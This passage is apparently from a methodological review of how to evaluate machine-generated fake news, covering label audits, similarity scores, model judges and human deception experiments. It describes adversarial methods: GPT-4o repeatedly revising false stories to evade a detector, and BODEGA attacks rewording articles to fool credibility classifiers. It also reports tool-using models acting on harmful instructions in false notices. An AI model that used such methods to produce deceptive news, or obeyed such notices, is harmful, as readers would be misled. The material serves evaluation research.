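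Topic can matter as much as authorship. The RoBERTa version trained only on human-written celebrity news labeled 83.7 percent of human-written true celebrity articles as true, but only 31.4 percent of those in a small PolitiFact set. The true PolitiFact articles were also far longer, so the two sets differed in more than topic. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* uses a style swap to separate such influences, testing whether writing style alone explains why language models doubt true entertainment stories.

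The evaluator should say which articles are translations. UFN2023, another Urdu dataset, takes its true articles from Urdu news sites, but many of its false ones are translated from an English dataset. A detector could therefore do well on it by recognising translated Urdu.

The balance of true and false claims can change over time even when the source stays the same. True claims made up 59 percent of the PolitiFact items from 2015 but only 34 percent of those from 2024. A program that called everything false would therefore have been 41 percent accurate on the 2015 items and 66 percent accurate on the 2024 items. Chen and colleagues discarded surplus items from the larger class before they compared years. They also reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to two classes, counting "half true" as true and "barely true" as false. Dividing the ratings at a different point would change both the balance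 of the test and its difficulty.

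## Checking that generated articles are false and well written

A language model told to falsify a story may leave it true, so even careful choice of source material does not guarantee correct labels. Evaluators therefore have to check the validity of the generated articles, that is, whether each article labelled false is false and whether someone can show it. They have to check quality separately, because a false article may be too garbled for anyone to believe.

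### What mislabelled articles do to the scores

Suppose that a share v of the articles labelled false are in fact true. A detector flags the genuinely false ones at its real recall, r, and the true ones at its false alarm rate, f. The researchers then measure

measured recall = (1 − v)·r + v·f

If v is 7 percent, r is 90 percent and f is 5 percent, the result is 0.93 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.8405, or about 84 percent. That is about six points below r, mostly because the detector correctly passes true articles. A perfect detector would score only 93 percent on this test.

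Mislabelling distorts the evasion rate more, and the distortion grows as detectors improve. If the same 7 percent of articles were mislabelled, a detector with a real recall of 99 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent would appear to miss 7.9 percent of the "false" articles. Nearly nine in ten of those misses would be true articles that it correctly passed.

Mislabelled articles can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. The f in the formula is the false alarm rate on machine-written true articles, which may be much higher than the rate on journalists' work. In the four-cell experiment on celebrity news, the RoBERTa version that relied on machine style wrongly flagged about 80 percent of machine-written true articles. A detector like that, with a real recall of 88 percent, would get a measured recall of 87.4 percent. It would score higher than the detector with a real recall of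 90 percent, because flagging a true article that was mislabelled as false counts as a correct detection.

ROC-AUC changes in a similar way. If the detector scores the mislabelled articles just like the other true ones, it can only rank the two groups against each other by chance, so the measured value is (1 − v) times the real value plus v times 50 percent.

### Falsifying news stories under controlled conditions

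One way to get reliable labels is to start from a true story and confirm that the generated version contradicts it. Chen and colleagues did this with 431 short NBC News stories from the first two weeks of March 2024. GPT-4o wrote a false version of each story, then revised it six more times using comments from a GPT-4o detector with access to a news archive.

In every round, each candidate had to pass two automatic checks. In the first, GPT-4o answered yes or no ten times on whether the new version contradicted the original, and more than eight answers had to be yes. The second required more than 60 percent of the text to overlap with the original, which kept the story about the same event. Of the candidates that passed, the system kept the one the detector rated most plausible.

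Selecting for plausibility in that last step risks favouring versions that contain no falsehood but slipped through the contradiction check, since these are likely to be very plausible. GPT-4o was also checking its own output. Taking ten answers from one model evens out random variation but can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Chen and colleagues therefore examined all 431 final pairs by hand and removed 29 (6.7 percent) in which the new version did not contradict the original. That left 402 true and 402 false stories. They also fact-checked 100 last-round items in shuffled order, without seeing the labels or the matching stories. With the help of Google they got 99 percent right, so a person with a search engine could establish the labels.

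The GPT-4o detector did steadily worse over the rounds. The table gives its ROC-AUC, in percent.

| Evidence available to the detector | First round | Last round | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 48.8 | 9.7 |
| In-house news archive | 82.4 | 64.9 | 17.5 |
| Google search results | 93.1 | 86.1 | 7.0 |

A growing number of accidentally true articles could also have caused the fall in ROC-AUC. Chen and colleagues ruled this out by comparing 100 pairs from the first and last rounds and finding a failure rate of around 7 percent in both. The articles therefore became harder to detect while remaining false. A constant share of mislabelled articles makes a fall in ROC-AUC look smaller, so at 7 percent a real fall of 17.5 points would be measured as 16.3.

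Some of the 17.5-point drop is specific to the detector that guided the revisions, since the other four models lost between 11.7 and 13.9 points with the same archive. The false stories were also longer than the originals, averaging about 53 words against 41, and all were machine-written, unlike the true ones. The prompted detectors had no labelled examples to learn these differences from, but a trained classifier could exploit them. Chen and colleagues warn that machine-writing patterns may limit the dataset's value for training.

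These scores are from 2024 models, and newer detectors do better. Ma and colleagues tested RADAR on this dataset and report that its small trained classifier beats general-purpose language models with retrieval. Some of that lead may come from recognising machine writing, since the classifier was trained on real news articles and machine-written false ones. On LiveFact, where people checked the claims, Xu and colleagues gave each model evidence from up to three days after the event. GPT-4o labelled 74.0 percent of the claims correctly, GPT-5.1 labelled 81.0 percent, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, labelled 77.3 percent. Current detectors would probably beat the 2024 scores on the NBC stories, but it is unclear by how much.

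### Auditing a sample

Checking every article by hand is practical for 431 short stories but much harder for the 6,798 full-length articles in ManyFake, so Wang and colleagues checked a sample. Two trained researchers each reviewed 480 articles, 80 for each of the six kinds of falsehood, and could consult outside fact-checking sources. They flagged 49. The third column of the table is an inference about how each problem would affect a detector's score, which the team did not measure.

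| Problem | Articles | Likely effect on recall | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused to write a false story | 7 | Unpredictable, since there is no story to judge | Removed |
| The text said that it was fictional | 7 | Raises it, since the text gives itself away | Removed |
| The text corrected the intended falsehood | 17 | Lowers it, since a good detector passes the article | Removed |
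| Nobody could confirm the story as true or false | 18 | Unclear, since there is no right answer | Kept |

Wang and colleagues then searched the whole dataset for the first three problems, using keywords and then a language model. They report that 96 percent of the sample passed after this cleaning. This matches the table, where removing the 31 articles with those problems leaves 449, of which 18 (4 percent) are unverifiable. When a detector does not flag an unverifiable article, the benchmark records a miss, although nobody can show that the detector was wrong.

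The researchers also conducted the audit on first drafts, before language models revised them, in some cases by adding true statements. Wang and colleagues screened the final versions for length, readability and repetition, none of which shows whether an article is still false.

A deeper problem is that ManyFake's labels are based on how each article was made. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify the articles claim by claim and that some may contain only slight distortions. Articles in one of their six categories place a claim in an invented context. If the claim is true, a detector that judges the central claim will call the article real, and this will be counted as an error. Marking the false statement in each article would let auditors check it and show what the detector was supposed to catch.

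The two reviewers agreed on 93.5 percent of the articles. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most articles were fine and two people who each flagged a random tenth of them would agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer flagged about a tenth of the articles, kappa was about 0.64. That is decent agreement, but the reviewers still disagreed on a fair number of articles.

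Validity can be very low. Kanaan and colleagues audited 150 supposedly misleading narratives and found none that was verifiably false, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 2.5 percent for the share of false items. Eight were misleading, but only because the researchers' own set-up had introduced a made-up statistic. Kappa was just 0.15 on the 60 narratives that both annotators reviewed, because they disagreed over which were true and which were unverifiable.

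Using these narratives to test detection of false articles would make a detector's recall look far too low. Of the 150, 114 were true, so v is 76 percent. Even if the other 36 all counted as false, a detector with a real recall of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent would have a measured recall of about 25 percent.

The main cause was that GPT-4o-mini selected the narratives for credibility and shareability, and no step checked them against a source. True statements do well on both criteria. Vagueness probably contributed to the unverifiable narratives, because statements about unnamed people are hard to refute. In a side experiment, two other models used phrases such as "many residents" and "local officials" about once or more per paragraph when asked for misinformation, but never in response to neutral requests.

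Kanaan and colleagues checked their separate set of 196 explicitly false notices more strictly. Before looking at a random sample of 50, they decided that at least 90 percent had to assert something false. Two of the authors labelled the notices independently and, after settling their disagreements, found that 48 of the 50 did. Setting the threshold in advance is good practice because researchers may otherwise be tempted to accept whatever figure they get.

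The sample size also matters. If an evaluator checks 100 articles and finds 7 invalid, the 95 percent confidence interval for the invalid share of the whole set is about 3 to 14 percent. With a measured recall of 84.1 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, real recall could be from about 87 to 97 percent. An audit of this size can reveal a severe problem like the one above, but it can't distinguish two good detectors that differ by a few points.

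### Readability, fluency and consistency

The cheapest quality checks are formulas. For ManyFake, Wang and colleagues computed word count, average sentence length, a readability score and a measure of repetition. The readability score is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade that a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

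An article with 450 words, 20 sentences and 720 syllables scores 0.39 × 22.5 + 11.8 × 1.6 − 15.59, or about 12, the last year of high school. The repetition measure is the most frequent word's share of the text. In normal English this word is usually "the", so the measure mainly detects articles in which the model kept repeating one word.

These formulas help find broken output. They can't show that an article is well written, because shuffling the words within every sentence would leave all four results unchanged.

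A measure of fluency, meaning natural and grammatical wording, needs to take word order into account. A common one is perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each successive word. The shuffled article would have high perplexity. Perplexity is less helpful for ranking modern generators, since one language model can usually predict another's text easily, whatever the content.

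Consistency is harder to measure, because a fluent article can contradict itself or common knowledge. In an early round of the NBC experiment, GPT-4o moved Iran's parliamentary election to Saudi Arabia, which has no elected parliament, but kept a reference to the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in Iran. The story was grammatical and demonstrably false, so it would pass checks of fluency and validity. The detector with the news archive rated its plausibility 2.06 out of 10. A fifth-round version, which was set in Iran again and contained a different falsehood, scored 9.17.

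An evaluator who reports only that both versions are false would miss this difference, and selecting by plausibility alone may leave them with true articles, as happened to Kanaan and colleagues. Evaluators therefore need both checks, and should do the validity check first.

### Checking that the meaning survives

Some attacks start with an article that a detector already flags and reword it until the detector no longer flags it. The evaluator then needs to check whether the reworded article keeps the original message, because a high evasion rate is meaningless if the attack has turned a false claim into a true one or into nonsense.

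The usual approach is to set a minimum similarity between the two texts and count only the successes above it. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, point out that there is no easy way to choose that minimum. Their benchmark, BODEGA, covers hyperpartisan news, propaganda, rumours and fact-checking, and its score has no cut-off for similarity:

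BODEGA score = success × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

Success is 1 if the detector changes its decision and 0 otherwise. Similarity of meaning is measured with BLEURT, a sentence-comparison model designed to judge the output of systems such as machine translators. Similarity of characters is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

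Suppose 12 such edits to a 400-character text change the detector's decision, and BLEURT gives a similarity of 0.80. The character similarity is 1 − 12/400 = 0.97, so the score is 1 × 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.776. The score for a whole test is the average over all articles, with failed attacks counting as zero.

The next table shows three of the eight attacks in the paper, on hyperpartisan news, with results averaged over four detectors.

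| Attack | Success | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of characters | Product of the three | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| DeepWordBug, which alters characters | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| SCPN, which paraphrases the whole text | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The products differ slightly from the reported scores because of rounding and because an average of products is not quite the same as a product of averages. SCPN's success rate is nearly as high as BERT-ATTACK's, but its score is zero because its output had so little in common with the original articles.

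Przybyła and colleagues also read 80 altered texts that BERT-ATTACK produced against the weakest detector, the 20 with the highest scores in each task. In 14 of them (17.5 percent), the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of the 14 were rumour threads and five were fact-checking items. Because the sample included only the highest-scoring texts, the share may well be higher among other successful attacks.

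One of the 14 was a correct statement that the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* dates from 1986. The attack changed the year to 1987, which made the statement false but altered only one character in about 265, so the character similarity is above 0.99. If the detector accepted the first version and rejected the second, it was right both times, but the score still counts the change as a successful attack.

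BODEGA can also give a faithful paraphrase too low a score, because completely new wording has low character similarity to the original. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that the parts of the score could have different weights for different kinds of text, but finding the right weights would require studying which changes people consider acceptable.

The score is also unsuited to experiments that turn true stories into false ones. These experiments aim to change one fact and keep the rest of the story the same, so moving a film from 1986 to 1987 would be a success. A similarity score can show that an article has stayed close to its source, but the contradiction check or a human reader is needed to tell whether the right claim is now false.

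When a generator is meant to change only the style, an evaluator can check whether any content was lost. Kanaan and colleagues did this after GPT-4o reworded some of their notices. A program checked that all links, numbers and contact details were still there, and a second model checked that no other content was missing. Two annotators then read a sample of 60 versions that had passed both checks, and judged that 55 kept both the meaning and the request to the reader.

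### Model judges and arenas

Formulas can't assess consistency or overall quality, and human readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model to grade the articles. The model judge receives the text and a description of what to look for, then returns a score or a choice. It can grade thousands of articles in an afternoon.

Instead of grading articles one at a time, a judge can compare them in pairs. In an "arena", a name taken from the website Chatbot Arena, the judge sees two articles from different generators and picks the better one. A rating system like the one used in chess turns many such choices into a ranking. If generators A and B have ratings of RA and RB, the expected share of wins for A is

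1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

A generator that wins 63 percent of its comparisons against another is therefore about 92 points ahead of it.

People often find it easier to choose between two articles than to rate one. Kanaan and colleagues had two people rate 180 narratives for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, and they gave the same rating 46 percent of the time (kappa 0.35). When they chose the more trustworthy of two narratives, with ties allowed, they agreed on 87 percent of 200 pairs (kappa 0.79).

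An arena only shows which generator did better, though, and the best of several weak generators may still be poor. If the judge picks the more believable article, a generator that often fails to introduce any falsehood could also finish first because its articles are true. The comparison is fair only if both articles started from the same story and passed a validity check.

Model judges may favour an article because of its position in the pair, because it is longer, or because the same model wrote it. Evaluators can reduce position bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the verdict stays the same. Matching the articles for length helps with length bias. To keep a judge from favouring its own writing, evaluators should choose one from a different model family than any of the generators. Xu and colleagues took a related precaution with LiveFact. An OpenAI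 model had written the claims, so they used a Qwen model to make a parallel version with fictional names, citing the risk of "preference leakage" between related models.

It is hard to prove from acceptance rates alone that a judge model favours its own narratives. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Beyond Belief*, accepted 79.9 percent of its own narratives and between 70.0 and 78.2 percent of those by the other three generators. The difference could equally reflect a mild preference for its own work or slightly better narratives. On education, however, it accepted 19.6 percent of its own and 37.8 percent of GPT-4o's.

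The same judge had a much stronger bias towards texts written as third-person reports. With topic and event held constant, it accepted 90 percent of these but only 45 percent of texts that gave the reader instructions. When Kanaan and colleagues later generated 800 scam-like notices about consumer finance and disaster relief, the judge accepted one. Anyone who used this judge to filter for quality would have removed almost all misinformation of this kind from the test without noticing.

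A judge therefore needs to be tested against human choices before anyone relies on its scores. Kanaan and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's choices with those of two annotators on 56 pairs of narratives, where the model had accepted one narrative in each pair and rejected the other. The annotators agreed with each other on 46 pairs, and in 29 of those (63 percent) they chose the narrative the model had accepted. With so few pairs, that result is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Kanaan and colleagues treat the judge as a tool for assembling a collection of texts, not for measuring how deceptive those texts are.

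## Measuring whether generated articles deceive readers

Researchers have to show a false article to readers to find out whether it deceives them, because even a well-written one can fool nobody. The result depends heavily on what the researchers ask those readers.

### Four outcomes

Experiments on machine-written misinformation measure four different outcomes, all of which are easy to describe as "convincing".

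| Outcome | What readers answer | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a fake for true | Is this story true? | Answers for false stories and for true ones |
| Taking machine text for human | Did a person or a machine write this? | Answers for machine-written and human-written text |
| Changing a belief | Do you agree with this statement? | People who read the article and people, chosen at random, who did not |
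| Being willing to share | Would you pass this on? | Answers for different versions, assigned at random |

The most direct measure of deceptiveness is how often readers take a fake article for true. How often they take machine text for human is the least direct, because a lie can work on readers who know that a machine wrote it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages shifted opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their opinions, their judgements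 of accuracy or their willingness to share. The experiment tested policy arguments, not falsehoods, but its results suggest that how human a text seems is a poor guide to how persuasive it is.

An accurate article can also change beliefs, so the belief-change design measures deception only when the statement is false. Researchers can add comparisons to this design. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes an experiment that varies the apparent author of a misleading article and tests whether a warning beforehand or a correction afterwards reduces its effect. Questions about sharing measure only intentions, not how many people a story would reach.

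Asking readers to label stories true or fake can change the result, since they probably read more suspiciously than someone scrolling through the news. Kanaan and colleagues measured a similar effect in language models that could use simulated tools, for example to make payments. The models carried out harmful instructions from false notices 15 percentage points more often when they were not first asked to rate the notice's credibility. Even after rating a notice untrustworthy, they acted on it in 27 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. These figures may not apply to people, but they are a good reason to measure verdicts and actions separately.

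### Telling true from false, or distrusting everything

If readers flag 80 percent of a generator's articles as fake, they may be good at spotting falsehoods or they may distrust most of what they read. Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory. It assumes that every story gives the reader some level of suspicion, and that the reader calls the story fake when suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion of true stories and suspicion of false ones each follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. Two numbers then describe the readers:

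d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of fakes that readers flag (their recall), and F is the share of true items they flag (their false alarm rate). The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The value d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures discrimination. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of the two curves, and it is 0 for readers who flag true and false stories equally often. The value c measures bias. It is positive for readers reluctant to call a story fake and negative for readers quick to do so.

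| | Fakes flagged (H) | True items flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.60 | 0.20 | about 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Group B | 0.80 | 0.42 | about 1.04 | −0.32 |

For group A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 0.253 + 0.842 = 1.095. Group B catches many more fakes but discriminates no better, because it is more suspicious of everything. (With 100 judgements of fakes and 100 of true items per group, each d′ would have a standard error of about 0.19, so the small difference between them means nothing.)

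The same articles would seem to fool 40 percent of the readers in group A and only 20 percent in group B, so how often a generator fools people is hard to interpret without F. Comparing two generators is safer if the same readers judge both sets of articles in mixed order, because they apply roughly the same threshold to both.

The formulas give no finite value when a reader flags all or none of the items, since z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total, so that 9 out of 9 becomes 9.5 out of 10. If readers give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers can use ROC-AUC. Under the bell-curve assumption, a d′ of 1.10 corresponds to an ROC-AUC of about 78 percent.

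The distinction between discrimination and bias matters in research on training people to resist misinformation. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a reanalysis of games that teach manipulation techniques, which found that players became more sceptical but no better at telling true news from fake. In the paper's own preregistered experiment, 749 US adults each rated the believability of 20 claims on a seven-point scale. Seven of the claims were true, and GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones. Some participants first read a briefing on persuasion strategies common in misinformation, with a reminder that using such a strategy does not make a claim false.

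Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in every group, so the briefing did not make people distrust claims in general. ROC-AUC was 76 percent without a briefing and 80 percent with one, or a d′ of roughly 1.0 and 1.2. The evidence for this gain is weak (p = 0.047, on a secondary measure). On the main measure, the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims, the briefing added 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. It added 0.42 points on claims about topics participants found unfamiliar, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.80.

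### Six ratings from two raters

In *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) proposed six ratings, each from 0 to 1, to measure more than whether readers spotted a fake. They used these ratings to compare eight ways of generating false medical news.

| Rating | What a score of 1 means | Range over the eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The article looks like fake news | 0.125–0.563 |
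| Neutral | The tone is neutral, not emotive | 0.875–1.000 |
| Informative | Concrete cases support the article's point | 0.688–0.931 |
| Consistent | The article has one main idea | 0.688–0.938 |
| Intention | The changes show an obvious malicious purpose | 0.531–0.781 |
| Detail | The changes affect the whole theme, not just details | 0.438–0.906 |

Only correctness measures deception, and a low score means the article deceived the raters. The neutral, informative and consistent ratings describe the writing. Raters judged intention and detail knowing that the article was fake, so those ratings describe how it was falsified. Ratings of style can't reliably replace correctness, because the method whose articles raters most often identified as fake (0.563) also had the second-highest score for neutrality.

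Each score is an average over 10 articles and 2 raters, so the uncertainty is large. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used more evaluators. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the correctness scores, calculated by treating each score as a share of yes-or-no answers. Two raters' judgements of the same article are not independent, because an obvious blunder will probably alert both, so the effective sample is between 10 and 20 judgements.

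| Method | Correctness | Interval with 20 judgements | Interval with 10 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' main method | 0.125 | 0.04–0.33 | 0.03–0.43 |
| Best rival method | 0.281 | 0.13–0.50 | 0.10–0.59 |
| Least deceptive method | 0.563 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.28–0.81 |

The gap between the main method and its best rival is 0.156. Even with 20 independent judgements per method, the interval for that gap runs from −0.09 to 0.40, so the rival may be just as deceptive. An experiment would need about 100 independent judgements per method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size. (The real sample may have been smaller than stated. Of the 48 published scores, 41 are multiples of 1/32, which fits 16 ratings in half-points better than 20.)

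Sun and colleagues report a significance test that favours their method, but it pools the human ratings with the results of automatic detectors, so it can't show which method fools people more. They also give no correctness score for the 10 true articles the raters saw, which rules out calculating d′.

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers much newer generators, using 5,880 articles produced by seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model judge scores each article from 1 to 5 on how checkable its claims are, how much harm they could do, how authoritative its sources look, how well it imitates legitimate journalism, and how much work a fact-check would take. Two people independently scored 100 of the articles to check the judge. The scores are useful for predicting which articles would take up fact-checkers' time, but all five are about how an article looks to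 someone screening it. An article could imitate journalism perfectly and still make a claim that few readers would believe.

### Authenticity and authorship on separate scales

When readers can only answer "real" or "fake", "fake" may mean that the story is untrue or that a machine wrote it. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (January 2026) presents JudgeGPT, a website that avoids this problem by asking about authenticity and authorship on separate sliders. The data came from 154 people, who made 918 judgements of short news texts in four languages. The collection had 2,301 texts, so at least 60 percent of them had received no judgement, and the data can only support averages over many texts.

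GPT-4 had the lowest of those averages. On a scale from 0 for human to 1 for machine, its texts averaged 0.20, while the other six models ranged from 0.44 to 0.58. In April, however, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reported on 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people. All six models in that analysis, including GPT-4, averaged between 0.44 and 0.55, with no significant differences. The January table omits the number of judgements behind each average, so GPT-4's low score may have been chance.

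Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. This may well be true, but their comparison relies on a small set of human-written texts, since about 98 percent were machine-written. They also compare authenticity scores by who wrote the text, not by whether it was true. They could have used the two sliders to calculate d′ separately for truth and for authorship, but did not.

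Participants in the April study became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 texts. After about 30, their accuracy fell and they answered "fake" more often (a lower c in signal detection terms). The median participant judged only 12 texts, so this pattern comes from a minority, but it is still a good reason to keep sessions short and shuffle the order. Sun and colleagues' test had 90 articles. If each rater read all of them, most of the verdicts came after the point where fatigue set in for the April participants.

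### Fakes that people write with AI

People can also use a language model as a writing assistant. For *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, researchers at Penn State University ran a competition in 2024 in which 110 participants used chatbots to write 252 fake stories. Another 84 people then each judged nine of the fake stories and nine real ones without using the internet.

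The readers identified about 60 percent of the fakes, roughly the same as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did about 68 percent better on real stories. Since GPT-4o can't have identified more than 100 percent of the real stories, the readers can't have identified more than about 60 percent, which means they flagged at least 40 percent as fake. With H at 0.60 and F at 0.40 or more, their d′ is at most about 0.5, less than half that of Group A in the example, which also catches 60 percent of fakes.

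The participants knew they were looking for fakes, and the researchers think this made them too suspicious. The researchers also chose unusual real stories, so readers would probably do better on ordinary news. GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage, since its training data could have included some of the real stories.

### Experiments on AI-written posts and propaganda

Two of the best-known controlled experiments used GPT-3, a model from 2020, so they are now mainly of historical interest as evidence of what generators can do. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people true and false tweets, some by real users and some by GPT-3. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, participants' average score for recognising false tweets was 0.92 when people had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had.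 The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about three extra mistakes per hundred false tweets. Participants also could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written.

*Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024) reports the opposite result. Participants misjudged 49.6 percent of human-written fake news and 36.3 percent of AI-written fake news. The two experiments used different texts, so they don't contradict each other, but they count against any general rule that AI-written fakes deceive better. The choice of human-written fakes matters as much as the choice of generator, because almost any generator will seem deceptive when compared with clumsy human writing.

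In the other GPT-3 experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured changes in belief. They took six articles from covert Iranian or Russian propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write three articles on the topic of each. They also summarised each original's main point in a sentence, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults said whether they agreed with these sentences. Each person answered for four topics without reading anything, and for the other two after reading an article on the topic.

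| What participants had read on the topic | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| An original propaganda article | 47.4% |
| A GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| A GPT-3 article, leaving out two that did not make the intended claim | 45.6% |

The last row shows that checking what articles claim also matters for persuasion scores. With the two off-topic articles removed, the difference between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. The study's highest figure for GPT-3, 52.7 percent, needs more caution because it counts only the best-performing article on each topic. The study used the same answers to pick those articles and to score them, so part of the lead is probably luck.

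This experiment also shows that propaganda can be persuasive even when most readers don't find it trustworthy. Only 38.7 percent of participants found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet reading it nearly doubled agreement with its claims. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that some of the six statements are debatable rather than false, so not everyone who changed their mind was deceived. They told participants afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources.

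Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used a similar design on a real campaign. DC Weekly, a website in a Russian influence operation, mostly copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when it began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. The researchers picked ten articles on the war in Ukraine from each period and used them in a survey of 880 US adults. Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree with the articles' main points, and the difference between the periods was not significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both, and their willingness to share did not fall. After it began using the model, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before then.

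These articles are more realistic than anything written for a laboratory, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of AI because DC Weekly changed which outlets it took stories from at about the same time as it started using AI. With only ten articles per period, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in persuasiveness.

The evidence on human readers comes from generators that are well out of date. Guo and colleagues' 2026 experiment used false claims written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *VEX-Bench* covers newer models but does not test whether people believe their articles. Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to be at least as persuasive as GPT-3, which seems likely, but their experiment doesn't show how much more persuasive they might be.

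### Can a detector stand in for readers?

Human experiments are slow and expose people to falsehoods. Some teams, including Tian and colleagues, run a human test alongside their detectors, but it would be much easier to assume that articles that fool a detector also fool people. Another shortcut is to have a language model rate credibility as if it were a reader. Guo and colleagues did this for 2,000 deliberately persuasive false claims because they thought it inappropriate to show participants that many. They say the results concern machine evaluators, not human persuasion.

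Some evidence supports the shortcut. Both people and models should notice gross errors, such as the story that placed Iran's election in Saudi Arabia. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the briefing helped both people and GPT-4o-mini most on claims they knew little about. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports correlations above 0.8 between a language model's labels and the majority vote of three people on 100 articles, for tasks such as judging factuality and spotting propaganda. However, these three people were computer science postgraduates who could consult reference evidence. Their agreement with the model suggests that it can match careful annotators, but not that it makes the same mistakes as ordinary readers.

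The Penn State results allow a rough test of whether a model's detection rate can stand in for that of ordinary readers. Across eight news topics, the share of fakes that people caught correlated with the share that GPT-4o caught at about 0.51, but with so few topics the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 0.89. For Gemini the correlation is 0.25. When the stories are grouped by the 11 techniques used to write them, the correlation for GPT-4o is only 0.12, and it drops to −0.34 if one technique with at most five stories is left out. These figures are too unstable to support using a model in place of readers.

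People and detectors can perform differently, as they did on local news. People identified 67 percent of the fake local stories, compared with 46 percent for Gemini and 29 percent for GPT-4o. The readers came from the university and probably knew the area, while the models' training data may have included little about it.

Older evidence on authorship detection supports the same conclusion. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways for GPT-2 to choose its next word.

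| Words that GPT-2 could choose from | Accuracy of a BERT classifier | Accuracy of trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 likeliest | 88% | 64% |
| The likeliest, up to 96% of total probability | 81% | 77% |
| All words | 79% | 71% |

The text that people found hardest to identify was the easiest for the classifier. When GPT-2 was limited to likely words, it made fewer of the odd choices that people notice, but it overused common words, which a classifier can detect. Both people and the classifier did slightly better on the middle setting than on the last, so the pattern is not a complete reversal. Accuracy also depended on who the readers were, as untrained online workers scored around 50 percent on the same task, no better than guessing.

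Credibility ratings from language models are not much better. Kanaan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between their model judge's scores and human ratings of trustworthiness on 180 narratives. In Guo and colleagues' work, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 1.29 points when GPT-4o-mini simulated US adults, but by only 0.23 points among real US adults. The benefit measured on simulated readers was therefore more than five times the benefit for real ones.

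Detector failure is therefore not a good substitute for human deception in general. It might still work for a particular detector and a particular kind of article. To check, an evaluator needs a few hundred articles that fact-checkers have confirmed as false, mixed with comparable true ones, and enough readers to judge each of them. For each false article, the evaluator calculates the share of readers who believed it and the detector's estimate of the probability that it was true. The rank correlation between the two shows how similarly the detector and the readers rank the articles.

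The number of readers matters because noisy scores make a correlation look weaker than it is. Each fake story in the Penn State competition had three readers. If half of all readers would believe a story, the share among three of them has a standard error of 29 percentage points, compared with 9 points among 30. The effect on the correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of reader scores × reliability of detector scores)

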